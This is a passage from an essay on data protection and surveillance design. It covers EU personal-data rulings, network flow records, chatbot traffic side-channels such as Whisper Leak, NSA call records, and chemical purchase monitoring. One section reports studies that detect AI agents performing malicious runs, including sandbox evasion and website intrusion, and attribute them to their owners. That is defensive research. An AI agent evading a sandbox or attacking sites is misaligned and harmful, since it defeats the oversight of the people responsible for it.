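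Breyer's success didn't mean the institutions had to delete their logs. On a strict reading, German law let website operators keep such data after a visit only for billing. The CJEU thought this too rigid, because keeping a public website running despite attacks may be a legitimate interest, and the law has to allow that interest to be weighed against users' rights.

### The number on the truck

The CJEU's *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023) arose from a dispute over spare parts. Scania, a Swedish maker of heavy trucks, let independent firms look up repair information on its website by entering the last seven figures of a vehicle identification number (VIN), the unique code a manufacturer assigns to each vehicle. It would not supply the VINs themselves. A repairer could read the VIN off the chassis or registration papers of a truck in the workshop, but parts wholesalers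 had no truck to read it from. Their German trade association, which together with its members accounts for 80% of turnover in the country's independent parts trade, sued for better access.

The court in Cologne thought that a VIN is generally not personal data. The CJEU agreed that the number is not personal "as such", since it identifies a vehicle. But EU law requires a vehicle's registration certificate to show the VIN with the holder's name and address. The VIN is therefore personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to connect it with a specific person. The CJEU left the Cologne court to determine whether the parts dealers had such means.

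If the firms receiving a serial number could link it to the vehicle's owner, the judges added, the number was also personal data "indirectly" for Scania, because Scania would be making it available to them. A manufacturer could therefore be handling personal data even if it couldn't identify any owners itself. The number is not personal data when the vehicle belongs to a company, as many heavy trucks presumably do.

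Scania still had to share the numbers. EU vehicle law requires manufacturers to do so to allow independent firms to compete, and the CJEU saw no less intrusive identifier that would work as well. As in Breyer's case, the finding that the data may be personal placed conditions on their use but did not prohibit it.

The law firm Matheson noted in *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute "Personal Data"* that the judges had avoided choosing clearly between the relative and objective tests. They came closer to choosing in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about people's opinions. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal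 data* (2025), the SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Each comment carried a code, and the SRB kept the information linking codes to names. Some respondents complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU institutions, argued that coded data stays personal for everybody because the key exists somewhere. The CJEU rejected this in September 2025. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte. For that, Deloitte would have to be unable to undo the coding or to identify the commenters some other way, such as by cross-checking against other data. If Deloitte's data might later reach someone able to identify the commenters, it would count as personal for that transfer and for anything the new holder did with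 it.

The EDPS still won the appeal, although the underlying dispute went back to the lower court. The CJEU judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's position at the time of collection, because people need to know who will receive their data when they decide whether to provide it. The SRB therefore had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, reads the judgment as a victory for the relative test. That seems right for recipients of data, but an organisation that collects data and keeps the key gains very little from the judgment.

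### Does everything become personal data?

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that the European definition of personal data was coming to cover nearly all data. Almost any information can relate to people by purpose or result once connected devices use it to decide how to treat them, and better analysis and larger datasets make more people identifiable. Her example was weather data on a street of bars in Eindhoven, where the city used sensors to anticipate and calm trouble. Even rainfall data could help predict and influence how people on the street behaved. If all data is personal, the GDPR's demanding duties apply to all of it, and Purtova thought nobody could keep complying with them. She proposed dropping the distinction between personal and other data and adjusting the level of protection to the situation.

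One reply is to judge whether data is personal by whether its holder can identify someone from it. The CJEU called the concept of personal data broad but "not unlimited", and reasoned that nobody can owe a duty to inform people they have no way of identifying. Under this test, a weather service that records rain over Eindhoven and has no access to the city's cameras is not handling personal data, whatever the city could do with the same records.

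The reply works fairly well for holders who keep their data to themselves, but less well once they share it. If the weather service sends its readings to the city, and the city can match them with identifiable people in the street, the Scania reasoning suggests that the readings may indirectly be personal data for the weather service too. Because the test also depends on what holders can do at the time, and linking datasets keeps getting easier, a 2025 ruling can't really refute Purtova's prediction.

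In 2007, the Article 29 Working Party warned against stretching data protection rules to situations that legislators never meant to cover. But it preferred to keep the definition of personal data wide and apply the duties more lightly where the risk to people is low. This approach is closer to Purtova's remedy than to the relative test, and it leaves much to regulators' judgment.

### The attempt to rewrite the definition

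In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. As White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026, the amendment would have established that data is not necessarily personal even if it could be used to identify someone. This seems to put *EDPS v SRB* into statute, but a definition based only on whether the current holder can identify someone would go further than that case, because it would drop the rule that data can be indirectly personal for whoever passes it on.

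The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, opposed the change. In their joint opinion, quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they wanted a definition of "what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to letting the Commission decide later, by implementing act, when coded data stops being personal.

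The member states sided with the regulators. Their first compromise text deleted the new definition, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. The position they announced on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and, White notes, adds standards for pseudonymisation. In June, Barczentewicz had complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council's approach gives more power to the regulators whose broad readings made reform necessary.

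The European Parliament had not settled its own position by 22 October, and the three institutions can't begin their joint negotiations until it does. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. On 19 November, a coalition that included the French human rights league (LDH) was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). In late 2026 the old definition still applied, and the Commission's version had little support among the member states.

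### One log in two offices

Suppose a chemical supplier puts trackers on its drums of solvent. A separate contractor runs the trackers and keeps a log of drum numbers, places and times, while the supplier keeps the customer accounts. The European rulings would probably treat the log like this:

| Who has the log | What they can link it to | Is it personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor, keeping the log to itself | Nothing, if the drums stay on large industrial sites | Probably not |
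| Contractor, sending the log to the supplier | The supplier's accounts, through the supplier | Indirectly, where the supplier can identify someone |
| Supplier | Its own customer accounts | Yes, where a customer is an individual or the log reveals what an employee did |

The same data can therefore be about drums for the contractor and about people for the supplier, but only if the two are separate organisations. The Article 29 Working Party considered a statistics institute that replaces names with codes and stores the key separately. It concluded that the data remains personal for the institute, which can be expected to use its own key. The data would likewise remain personal for a supplier that moved its tracker log to another floor. Separation also fails if the log alone identifies people, for example by showing that a drum spends every night at the same private house.

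The same reasoning would apply to the serial number or hardware fingerprint of an AI chip. If the chip is in a researcher's home computer, anyone with the sales record can identify the researcher from it. The identifier of a chip in a company's data centre may not be linked to any particular person.

The conclusion that the contractor is probably not handling personal data is less certain if the trackers are there to catch criminals. The German websites couldn't get a visitor's name from the internet provider themselves, but they could report an attack to authorities who could. In much the same way, a contractor can report a missing drum to the police, who can then demand the buyer's name from the supplier. Monitoring for bomb-makers will usually involve personal data because its alarms are supposed to lead to a person, whereas monitoring for battery faults might not. The GDPR does not cover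 criminal investigations by the police, which come under separate European rules.

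## Network traffic records: finding malware and learning about users

The logs in Breyer's case recorded visits to a handful of German websites. A network operator, such as an internet provider, a university or a government department, can keep a more compact record that covers every site people visit through the network. A flow is a series of packets travelling between two computers. A flow record describes it in a line or so: the IP address at each end, the port numbers (which indicate the type of service, such as 443 for encrypted web pages), the protocol, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. Like an itemised phone bill, a flow record is metadata, meaning data about a communication other than its content.

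Flow records help expose malware because much malware has to communicate with whoever controls it. Suppose an infected office computer contacts the attacker's server every ten minutes for instructions, sending about 300 bytes each time. This adds 144 nearly identical lines to the log each day, including overnight. People don't browse that regularly, but legitimate software does check for updates on a schedule, so an analyst has to look up the server's address. If it belongs to an attacker, searching the log for it will find other infected machines.

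If another company discovers the server in June, the analyst can also search old records to find out which machines contacted it in March. But this is possible only if somebody stored everyone's flows in March, before anyone knew which ones would matter. The alternative is to compare traffic with known signs of malware as it passes and discard whatever doesn't match. That is much closer to Garfinkel's bomb dog, but it can't show which machines contacted a server before it was discovered.

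### EINSTEIN, which does both

The US government's EINSTEIN system monitors traffic between civilian federal agencies and the internet. *Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (2009) describes its early versions in detail. It is an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law.

EINSTEIN 1 logs packet headers: the source and destination addresses, the packet's size, the protocol, and the date and time. Analysts later search these logs for break-ins. EINSTEIN 2 added sensors that temporarily copy all traffic to and from participating agencies, including its content. The sensors search the copy for signatures, which are patterns analysts have already found in malicious code. When they find a match, the system sends an alert with the addresses and the time. It also stores the matching packets, which can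 include whole emails, and promptly deletes the rest.

Judged by what it keeps about people whose traffic is clean, EINSTEIN 1 is arguably more intrusive than EINSTEIN 2. EINSTEIN 1 doesn't read the content of traffic, but it keeps a record of every connection that anyone at an agency makes. EINSTEIN 2 scans everyone's content but keeps almost nothing about people whose traffic is clean. However, EINSTEIN 2 was added to EINSTEIN 1 rather than replacing it, and its alerts include a copy of the email that triggered them.

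Federal employees click through a notice when they log on, agreeing that the government may monitor anything on its systems, so the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they had no reasonable expectation of privacy there. Outsiders who write to them haven't agreed to this, but the office reasoned that anyone who sends a message takes the risk that its recipient has consented to monitoring. In August 2009, under a new administration, the office's *Reaffirming Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* endorsed this reasoning and concluded that state wiretapping laws couldn't block the monitoring. Both opinions apply the reasoning about senders even to someone who writes to a friend's personal email address without knowing that the friend works for the government and reads personal email at the office.

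The January opinion also compared EINSTEIN 2 with the drug dog in *Place* and the cocaine test in *Jacobsen*. The office claimed only "some support" from those cases, because malicious code in an email "may or may not be analogous" to contraband. That caution seems right to me, because people whose email carries a virus are usually victims, whereas people carrying cocaine usually know it. Even an accurate match can therefore lead the government to store an innocent person's email.

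The employees' notice permits monitoring "for any lawful government purpose", which is much wider than EINSTEIN 2's purpose of protecting networks, and the office expressly declined to say whether the consent would cover other searches. The Department of Homeland Security may also pass alerts to law enforcement, which the office called an ancillary feature. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued in *Office of Legal Counsel Reaffirms Legality of Einstein 2.0* (2009) that the Privacy Act, which governs federal records about individuals, should apply. The national-security blog emptywheel quotes a newspaper journalist's conjecture that the legal reasoning in the January opinion may echo the secret analysis behind warrantless searches of Americans' cross-border messages.

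A signature can only detect a threat that somebody has already identified. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that EINSTEIN's signatures covered 29 of the 489 known vulnerabilities it checked in common software, about 6%. In 2020 Russian intelligence got into several federal agencies through a tampered update to SolarWinds' network software, and EINSTEIN issued no alert because it had no signature for the attack.

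Under a later version, EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, internet providers blocked malicious emails and connections before they reached the agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which took over the system, has been replacing it piece by piece. A newer service blocks lookups of malicious web addresses, and in its 2024 budget the agency moved much of the analysis to a separate data system. Encryption has made content scanning at the edge of a network less useful, so defenders depend more on metadata.

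### What phone bills and chatbot traffic reveal

People who defend mass surveillance often offer to collect only metadata as a concession to privacy. *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) is the best-known test of how much privacy this protects. Its 823 volunteers installed an app that shared their phone logs, which covered about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts and contained numbers but no names. The researchers found names for more than four in five of a sample of the numbers, using automated searches of public directories, some manual searching and a cheap commercial database.

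The researchers then looked at what they could infer from the calls. One volunteer had been in touch with neurologists, a specialist pharmacy and a helpline for a drug that treats only relapsing multiple sclerosis. MindBlog (2016) reproduced a list of the other inferences, which included a heart condition, an interest in buying a rifle, a plan to grow marijuana and an abortion. The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the rifle from public sources, but most of the striking examples remained inferences. In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) quoted, they also acknowledged that their dataset was small and unrepresentative. This makes it hard to estimate how often call records reveal such details, but does much less to weaken the evidence that they can.

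According to *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, the appeal to metadata is at least partly flawed because learning algorithms are good at finding sensitive facts in patterns and because people use the word "metadata" rather loosely. For example, the number dialed in a call to an abortion clinic is metadata, but it more or less reveals what the call was about.

A chatbot usually sends its reply in small pieces as it generates them. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant to each piece's length, so someone watching the connection sees a sequence of sizes and pauses. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether that sequence reveals the topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about their chosen sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 language models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions.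 They then trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

They scored each classifier on how well it found the target conversations without flagging others, with 100% as a perfect score. The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models. Amazon's Nova Lite was the most resistant, at 71%.

Nearly half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, a far higher share than an internet provider would see. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

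This projection probably overstates the eavesdropper's accuracy. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% straight to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary conversations would cause that drop, so the test set was probably about that size, which is too small to measure very low false-alarm rates. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 5,000 would more likely than not raise no false alarms in such a test. Given 50,000 ordinary conversations and five about money laundering, the same classifier would flag ten ordinary conversations and one about money laundering. Microsoft's public summary, *Whisper Leak* (2025), warns that the figures are projections from limited data. Even so, a secret police force might be willing to question eleven people to find one, or could watch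 the same person for a month to become more certain.

Whisper Leak is also a yes-or-no sensor, since it reports only whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. The dog's yes-or-no answer protected people because it was about a bomb. But Whisper Leak's answer is about what somebody asked a chatbot, so using it means monitoring a person, even if it makes no errors and stores nothing.

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's method, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the reply. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though Microsoft no longer considers the risk practical. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never answered.

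Researchers disagree about how much protection such fixes give. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that existing defences in seven chatbot deployments were ineffective, and that its own method recovered users' prompts and the replies with an average success rate of 95%. *SkillWatermark* (2026), by contrast, describes padding and batching as having defeated an older attack that reconstructed text from word lengths. It adds that Whisper Leak's success depends on how well its training prompts cover what users ask. That criticism is partly fair, because an eavesdropper has to choose the topic and collect examples in advance, but Whisper Leak's classifiers did recognise wordings that weren't in their training data.

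Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten fairly small models that they ran themselves. A classifier using only the replies' packets correctly identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as writing code or summarising, 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The classifier had to choose from a fixed list, which makes the task easier than real eavesdropping.

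Their most useful result for designing a monitoring system is that, given only the total volume of the reply, the classifier identified the kind of request 37% of the time and the model 23% of the time. With the full packet-by-packet detail, it identified the model 96% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary flow record keeps totals but not packet-by-packet detail, so an archive of flow records would support much weaker inferences about chatbot conversations than a full packet recording. It would still show when somebody used a chatbot, for how long and how often.

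Those habits are revealing over time. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a method that works out from encrypted traffic which AI agents a person uses, then infers the person's occupation from the mix. (An agent here is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks.) *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) took a model trained only to recognise websites from their traffic and, with very little extra work, used it to infer what type of user was browsing. With a small classifier added, the model's accuracy was about 20 to 30 percentage points higher than the same method achieved with random features. The "users" were AI programs playing 15 characters, so real people may be harder to sort.

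### Archives that found other uses

Phone companies keep call records mainly to send bills. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting such records in bulk, including those of calls within the United States. From 2006 a secret court approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Analysts started from a number they linked to terrorism and looked up its contacts, then the contacts' contacts, and, for years, the contacts of those people too. If everyone has 75 contacts and none of them overlap, the second step reaches 5,625 people and the third about 422,000. The government later cut three steps to two, and Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window could further reduce the number of people reached.

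The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the programme's record in January 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, it had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He wasn't plotting an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

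Defenders of the programme replied that it had value beyond foiling plots, because a search that finds no American contacts lets investigators concentrate on other countries. That benefit is real but modest given that the programme collected records of nearly everybody's calls, and investigators could often get the same reassurance by asking phone companies about particular numbers. Three of the board's five members concluded that the programme lacked a proper legal basis and should end.

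In 2015 Congress replaced the NSA's bulk collection of call records with a system that left the records at the phone companies until the NSA asked for them. The NSA shut that system down in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that it had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The narrower design improved privacy but didn't make call records any more useful for finding terrorists. Analysts can find malware by searching for a pattern, such as contact with its server every ten minutes, but a terrorist's phone calls mostly look like anyone else's.

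Flow records have also been put to new uses because companies sell them. Team Cymru, an American security company, collects flow data from network operators in exchange for information about threats. It also sells access to a product called Augury. The news site Motherboard reported in 2022 that the US Navy, the Army, Cyber Command and a Defense Department counterintelligence agency had together paid at least $3.5 million for it. That September, Senator Ron Wyden wrote that a whistleblower had complained that the Naval Criminal Investigative Service was using purchased data without a warrant. In letters that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it buys flow data, including records of communications entirely within the United States. It said the data helps protect military contractors from hackers.

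That purpose is ordinary for flow records, and nothing public shows that the NSA used them for anything else. But the same addresses and times can also show which websites a suspect visited. An agency may need a court order to demand the records from a provider, but the government has maintained that it doesn't need one to buy what any company could buy. *Chatrie* doesn't settle this, because the police in that case demanded data from Google that nobody had offered for sale. The operators' customers are unlikely to know that their provider shares flows with a security company, let alone who buys them afterwards.

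### Keeping addresses apart from names

In April 2024, the CJEU tried to prevent this kind of drift through system design in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-470/21). A French authority sends warnings to people who share copyrighted films and music online. Rights holders collect the file-sharers' IP addresses and give them to the authority, which asks internet providers for the subscribers' names. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net objected that this depends on providers storing everybody's IP addresses.

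In 2020 the CJEU treated the general retention of IP addresses as a serious interference with privacy, which only serious crime or threats to public security could justify. In 2024 it decided that retention need not be a serious interference if nobody can use the stored data to draw precise conclusions about someone's private life. Providers must keep IP addresses, names and other traffic data strictly apart, in secure systems that make the separation effectively watertight. They may link an address to a name only through a process that leaves the separation intact, and a public body other than the one seeking the names must regularly check these arrangements. If these conditions are met, a country may require providers to retain addresses even to fight ordinary offences.

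The separation works because the provider's list shows only who had an address at a given moment. The authority already knows from rights holders that the address was sharing a film. It learns a name from the list, but nothing about where else that person went online. A flow record would fail the test because it puts the address and its destinations on the same line. The ruling therefore does not support storing everyone's flow records in case they prove useful.

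The CJEU also noted that the authority could build up its own profile of a person, because it learns another film title with every warning, and a title may reveal something about the person's politics or sexuality. A court or an independent body must review the request before the authority links a name to the titles for a third time, which could lead to prosecution. This review can't be fully automated.

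Critics can fairly object to the word "watertight", because the provider holds both compartments and links the data in them whenever the authority sends a valid request. The authority sends many such requests. The design's strength depends on the audits and on later governments leaving the rules alone. It is still a more precise safeguard than a promise to collect only metadata, because it specifies which pieces of metadata must be kept apart.

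### Spotting an AI agent, and finding its owner

Network defenders now also want to know what AI agents are doing. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out to help organisations check agents' behaviour without reading private content. They recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, three of them malicious: breaking into a practice website, writing attack code and evading a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain a program). They then tried 13 existing traffic analysis methods.

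All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the test runs correctly, but labeling every run harmless would also have achieved 90%, because 189 of the 209 runs were harmless. Seven methods missed more than half of the 20 malicious runs. Four of those seven caught nearly every attack on the website but no malicious runs of the other two kinds. Probing a website produces distinctive traffic, whereas an agent that writes malicious code exchanges much the same packets as one that writes ordinary code.

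Some methods did much better. One caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two harmless ones. With so few malicious runs, these figures are rough. Even if they are accurate, about 93% of that method's alarms would be false in a company where one run in a thousand is malicious.

Detectors can work much better when they have access to the content of traffic. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) studied a related problem, attacks that tamper with what an agent sends to its tools or receives from them. Detectors were scored on how likely they were to rank a randomly chosen attacked session above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Those with only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, scored about 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks, while those that could also read the text scored above 0.89. The attacked sessions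 all came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise the model. The gap is still large enough to make monitoring only metadata harder to justify, but the text that reveals an attack also contains whatever the user asked for.

Metadata too weak to catch a malicious coder may still be good enough to monitor an employee. Li and colleagues also tested whether the methods could tell which of five broad kinds of work an agent was doing, and the best method was right 73% of the time. An employer could use such a method to track what staff are working on, and the researchers acknowledge that outsiders could use these tools to infer private activities.

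Websites can often tell AI agents from humans by their traffic. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), researchers recorded visits to a website they had built by six AI agents, human users and traditional crawlers. They told all of them apart with 100% accuracy from the timing of requests, technical details of the connection and behaviour on the page. This was a controlled test, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that agents can reach a website by nearly all the same routes as people and older bots, and that ordinary scripts can pose as agents. Companies that see a large share of web traffic are probably best placed to tell agents from other visitors, which would give a few companies another reason to monitor much of that traffic.

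Recognising the type of agent doesn't identify the person running it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains why that person is hard to identify. The operators of a website under attack can see the agent's traffic and actions, but can't tell which AI company's model is behind them or which customer is using it. The AI company has detailed logs tied to customer accounts, but no efficient way to find the relevant session among all those running at once. The paper cites as an example the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

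The proposed remedy is a protocol that lets the victim send the AI company a request based on what it observed, which the company can match to a session and an account. Agents wouldn't have to identify their owners everywhere they go. This resembles the French arrangement, which keeps activity and names separate but provides a controlled way to connect them. However, the AI company's logs are far more revealing than an internet provider's list of addresses, because they can show what the customer asked the agent to do. They might also show that the customer never asked for the attack. Once it has found the account, the company could warn the operator or shut the agent down itself, and disclose the name only when it receives a valid legal demand.

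## Purchase records for explosive ingredients and cold medicine

Shops that sell precursors face much the same choice as network operators. They can watch for suspicious sales and keep no records of the others, or they can keep records of every sale so that police can search them later. The European Union mainly uses the first method for ingredients of explosives. The United States uses the second for a cold medicine that some people turn into methamphetamine.

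### Reporting the odd sale

Regulation 2019/1148, which the European Union (2019) adopted to make homemade explosives harder to produce, has applied since February 2021. Members of the public need a licence to buy certain "restricted" chemicals above set concentrations. No licence is available for some of these, because legislators thought private individuals had no legitimate use for them. National authorities must screen applicants and check for a criminal record, according to the news site EUbusiness. Other listed chemicals remain on open sale, but sellers must report suspicious transactions involving either group.

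Sellers have 24 hours to report a suspicious transaction, starting when they first consider it suspicious, according to the European Parliament's summary. They may also refuse the sale. The reporting duty also applies to online marketplaces and covers attempted purchases. Each EU country runs a contact point that takes reports day and night.

The Regulation requires sellers to consider all the circumstances and lists the behaviour that should worry them. A customer may seem unclear about what the product is for, or unable to explain it plausibly. They may want a quantity, concentration or combination that is uncommon for legitimate use, refuse to prove their identity or address, or insist on an unusual method of payment, such as a large sum in cash. Only the quantity, concentration or combination concerns the goods. Although the law specifies the chemicals, the other signs leave sellers to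 judge customers, largely by their manner, and someone who is shy or speaks the language badly could easily make a poor impression.

A private customer who buys one of the openly sold chemicals without arousing suspicion leaves no record under these rules. But anyone selling restricted chemicals to a business must ask for identification, the customer's line of business and the intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months, during which inspectors and police may see them. So the European system does record some ordinary purchases, though far fewer than the American system.

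It is hard to tell how much harm the Regulation prevents. The European Commission calls it a key instrument against terrorism and lists attacks in which terrorists used homemade explosives, from the Paris attacks of 2015 to one in Lyon in 2019. These all happened under a looser regulation from 2013, so they show that the old rules could fail, but not how many people either set of rules has stopped. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* lists 2 February 2026 as the date for the evaluation that the law requires. In a consultation on updated rules, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the Commission asked how effective and costly the Regulation is, whether it suits the current threat, and how it affects fundamental rights.

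### A payment of 121 kroner

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people by setting off a bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then shooting people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. More than seven months earlier, Norway's domestic security service, PST, had received his name on a list of people who had paid a Polish chemical seller. *Rapport fra 22. juli-kommisjonen* (2012), the report of the official inquiry by the 22 July Commission, gives the fullest account of what happened to that list.

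SBS's *Police probed Breivik in March* (2011) reported that, days after Breivik's attacks in Norway, the head of the security service PST initially said a list of 50 to 60 names had arrived in March. The list actually had 41 names and arrived by email on 3 December 2010. PST archived the email on 10 March, which may explain the mistake about the date.

The list came from Global Shield, a six-month operation in which customs services from about 70 countries monitored shipments of 14 chemicals. Norway's customs directorate gave the work to an adviser who had little time for it. A large Norwegian fertiliser company traded too much for him to handle, so he looked only at imports by private individuals, which he expected to be more suspicious anyway. In October he sent PST eight names. An officer searched the service's intelligence register for them and found nothing.

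In November the adviser noticed that a Norwegian had imported one of the 14 chemicals, along with several others, from Poland. The sender looked like a private person but turned out to own a firm called Likurg, which sold chemicals through a website with a Norwegian version. People on an online forum for fireworks enthusiasts were discussing it. The adviser then searched a state register of foreign payments for the firm's name and found 63 payments from 41 people. Breivik's payment of 121.22 kroner, about €15, was the smallest, and the entry did not show what he had bought.

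Global Shield had flagged another man's parcel, so it isn't quite right that customs flagged Breivik's chemicals. The adviser used a register full of lawful payments to get from the chemical to the seller, and from the seller to everyone who had paid it. Within about a month, an operation to watch 14 substances had produced a list of 41 people, with no evidence at that point that any of them had bought those substances.

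PST searched its register for the importer that same day and found nothing. It did not search for the 41. Meanwhile, the postal service told the adviser that it was worried about the growing number of cheap parcels of chemicals from Poland. The Directorate for Civil Protection told him that private individuals could lawfully possess everything in the importer's parcel, but that the contents could be used to make explosives and the police should know. The adviser forwarded this to PST on 6 December.

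For nearly five months PST could not settle who should handle the tip. The non-proliferation section said that it dealt with exports of chemicals, not imports. An officer in the counter-terrorism section who worked on weapons had wanted the case since February, but he needed his manager's approval, and the manager was waiting for his own superior. On 28 April 2011 PST assigned him the case. He replied that he would be on leave and holiday for the next ten weeks and would work on it over the summer, but he had still not got to it when the bomb went off.

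### What a check would have found

PST's 2012 self-evaluation, *Evalueringsrapport*, reconstructs what its officers would have seen if they had looked up all 41 people in December. Only one was in PST's intelligence register, and it wasn't Breivik. Police registers mentioned 20 of them. One was there because officers had contacted them about loud music, and 13 had gun licences. A 15-year-old had set off a small explosive charge, and a 17-year-old had reportedly phoned a farm supplier to ask about making explosives.

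Breivik's entry showed a fine for graffiti in 1996, a conviction for drunk driving on a moped in 1997, a financial case that police had dropped, and licences for two rifles. He had made about 100 foreign payments, compared with an average of just over 70 for the people on the list. PST concluded that none of this would have drawn attention to him, which seems right, since an officer with time for only three or four of the 41 people would have chosen others.

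A better clue appeared later that month, when Breivik's company paid another Polish firm more than 15,000 kroner, over 120 times the first payment. The payment was for a substance on the Global Shield list, but the payment register did not record products. Breivik collected the goods in Sweden, so Norwegian customs had no record of the import either. To learn what he had bought, PST would have had to ask the Polish authorities to make enquiries at the firm.

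The 22 July Commission was more critical. It thought PST had judged itself against its usual practices, chiefly checking whether a name was already in a register. Few terrorists who carry out an attack will be in one beforehand, so finding nothing there should not end an enquiry. If PST had asked customs and the postal service, it might have found that Breivik had bought a helmet, a bulletproof vest and a rifle part. It might also have noticed that he had recently set up a farming company while living in an Oslo apartment block. But this would have taken unusual persistence, strained the customs service's confidentiality rules and competed with cases where the threat was more concrete. The Commission called PST's leadership and handling of the tip blameworthy, but could not conclude that the service could or should have found him. It was firmer about the police response on the day of the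 attacks, saying the attacker "could have been stopped earlier", as quoted by NewsInEnglish.no (2012).

For a danger this rare, the list was remarkably accurate. One of the 41 people on it was preparing a massacre, in a country of about five million. The list looks better in hindsight, though, since it is famous only because he was on it. The adviser also sent PST the eight names in October and more than 20 others in February, and those have been forgotten. Even at one in 41, somebody has to investigate 40 people who are not preparing an attack, and PST doubted that it could justify such intrusive checks on people it had no reason to suspect.

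After the attacks, PST contacted 139 people who had dealt with Breivik's suppliers, 29 of them from the December list. Twelve gave it some cause for concern. Five of these had bought chemicals out of an interest in fireworks, and others were mentally unstable, making drugs or running a business. Two people, both from the December list, attracted particular attention, and police arrested and detained one of them. The December search found 41 names, but the same search would have found 62 in April and 76 on the day of the attacks.

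The two reports also differ over what Norwegian law allowed. PST may keep a name for four months while it checks whether the information is relevant, and must then delete it if nothing turns up. PST pointed out that an entry made in December would have lapsed in early April, before Breivik moved to the farm where he built the bomb. The Commission had little doubt that PST could have registered all 41 people and used the four months to investigate them. It considered the rules a reasonable balance and blamed a culture of caution among staff. PST's evaluation suggests a plausible reason for that caution, since overseers check whether PST has recorded names it should not have, but nobody checks whether it has missed any.

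Its most useful idea is that PST could have asked fertiliser sellers to report any customer who struck them as odd. The European Regulation now requires something similar of sellers. PST rejected a register of everyone who buys fertiliser, because nearly all of them are lawful customers and the data might not help much anyway. But it thought it not unlikely that, if sellers had been asked to report odd customers, Breivik's purchase in May 2011 would have led to a report, and perhaps a visit to the farm. However, Breivik had set up a farming business, and a farmer ordering fertiliser in spring would not normally look suspicious, so much would have depended on whether he could talk convincingly about farming.

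### Recording every packet of cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and the essential ingredient in most of the methamphetamine that small American laboratories make. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, which took effect in stages during 2006, made shops keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter. As passed by Congress, the act requires customers to show photo identification and sign a logbook that lists the product, the quantity, their name and address, and the date and time. The only exception is for a single package containing no more than 60 milligrams, about one adult dose. The seller must keep each entry for at least two years.

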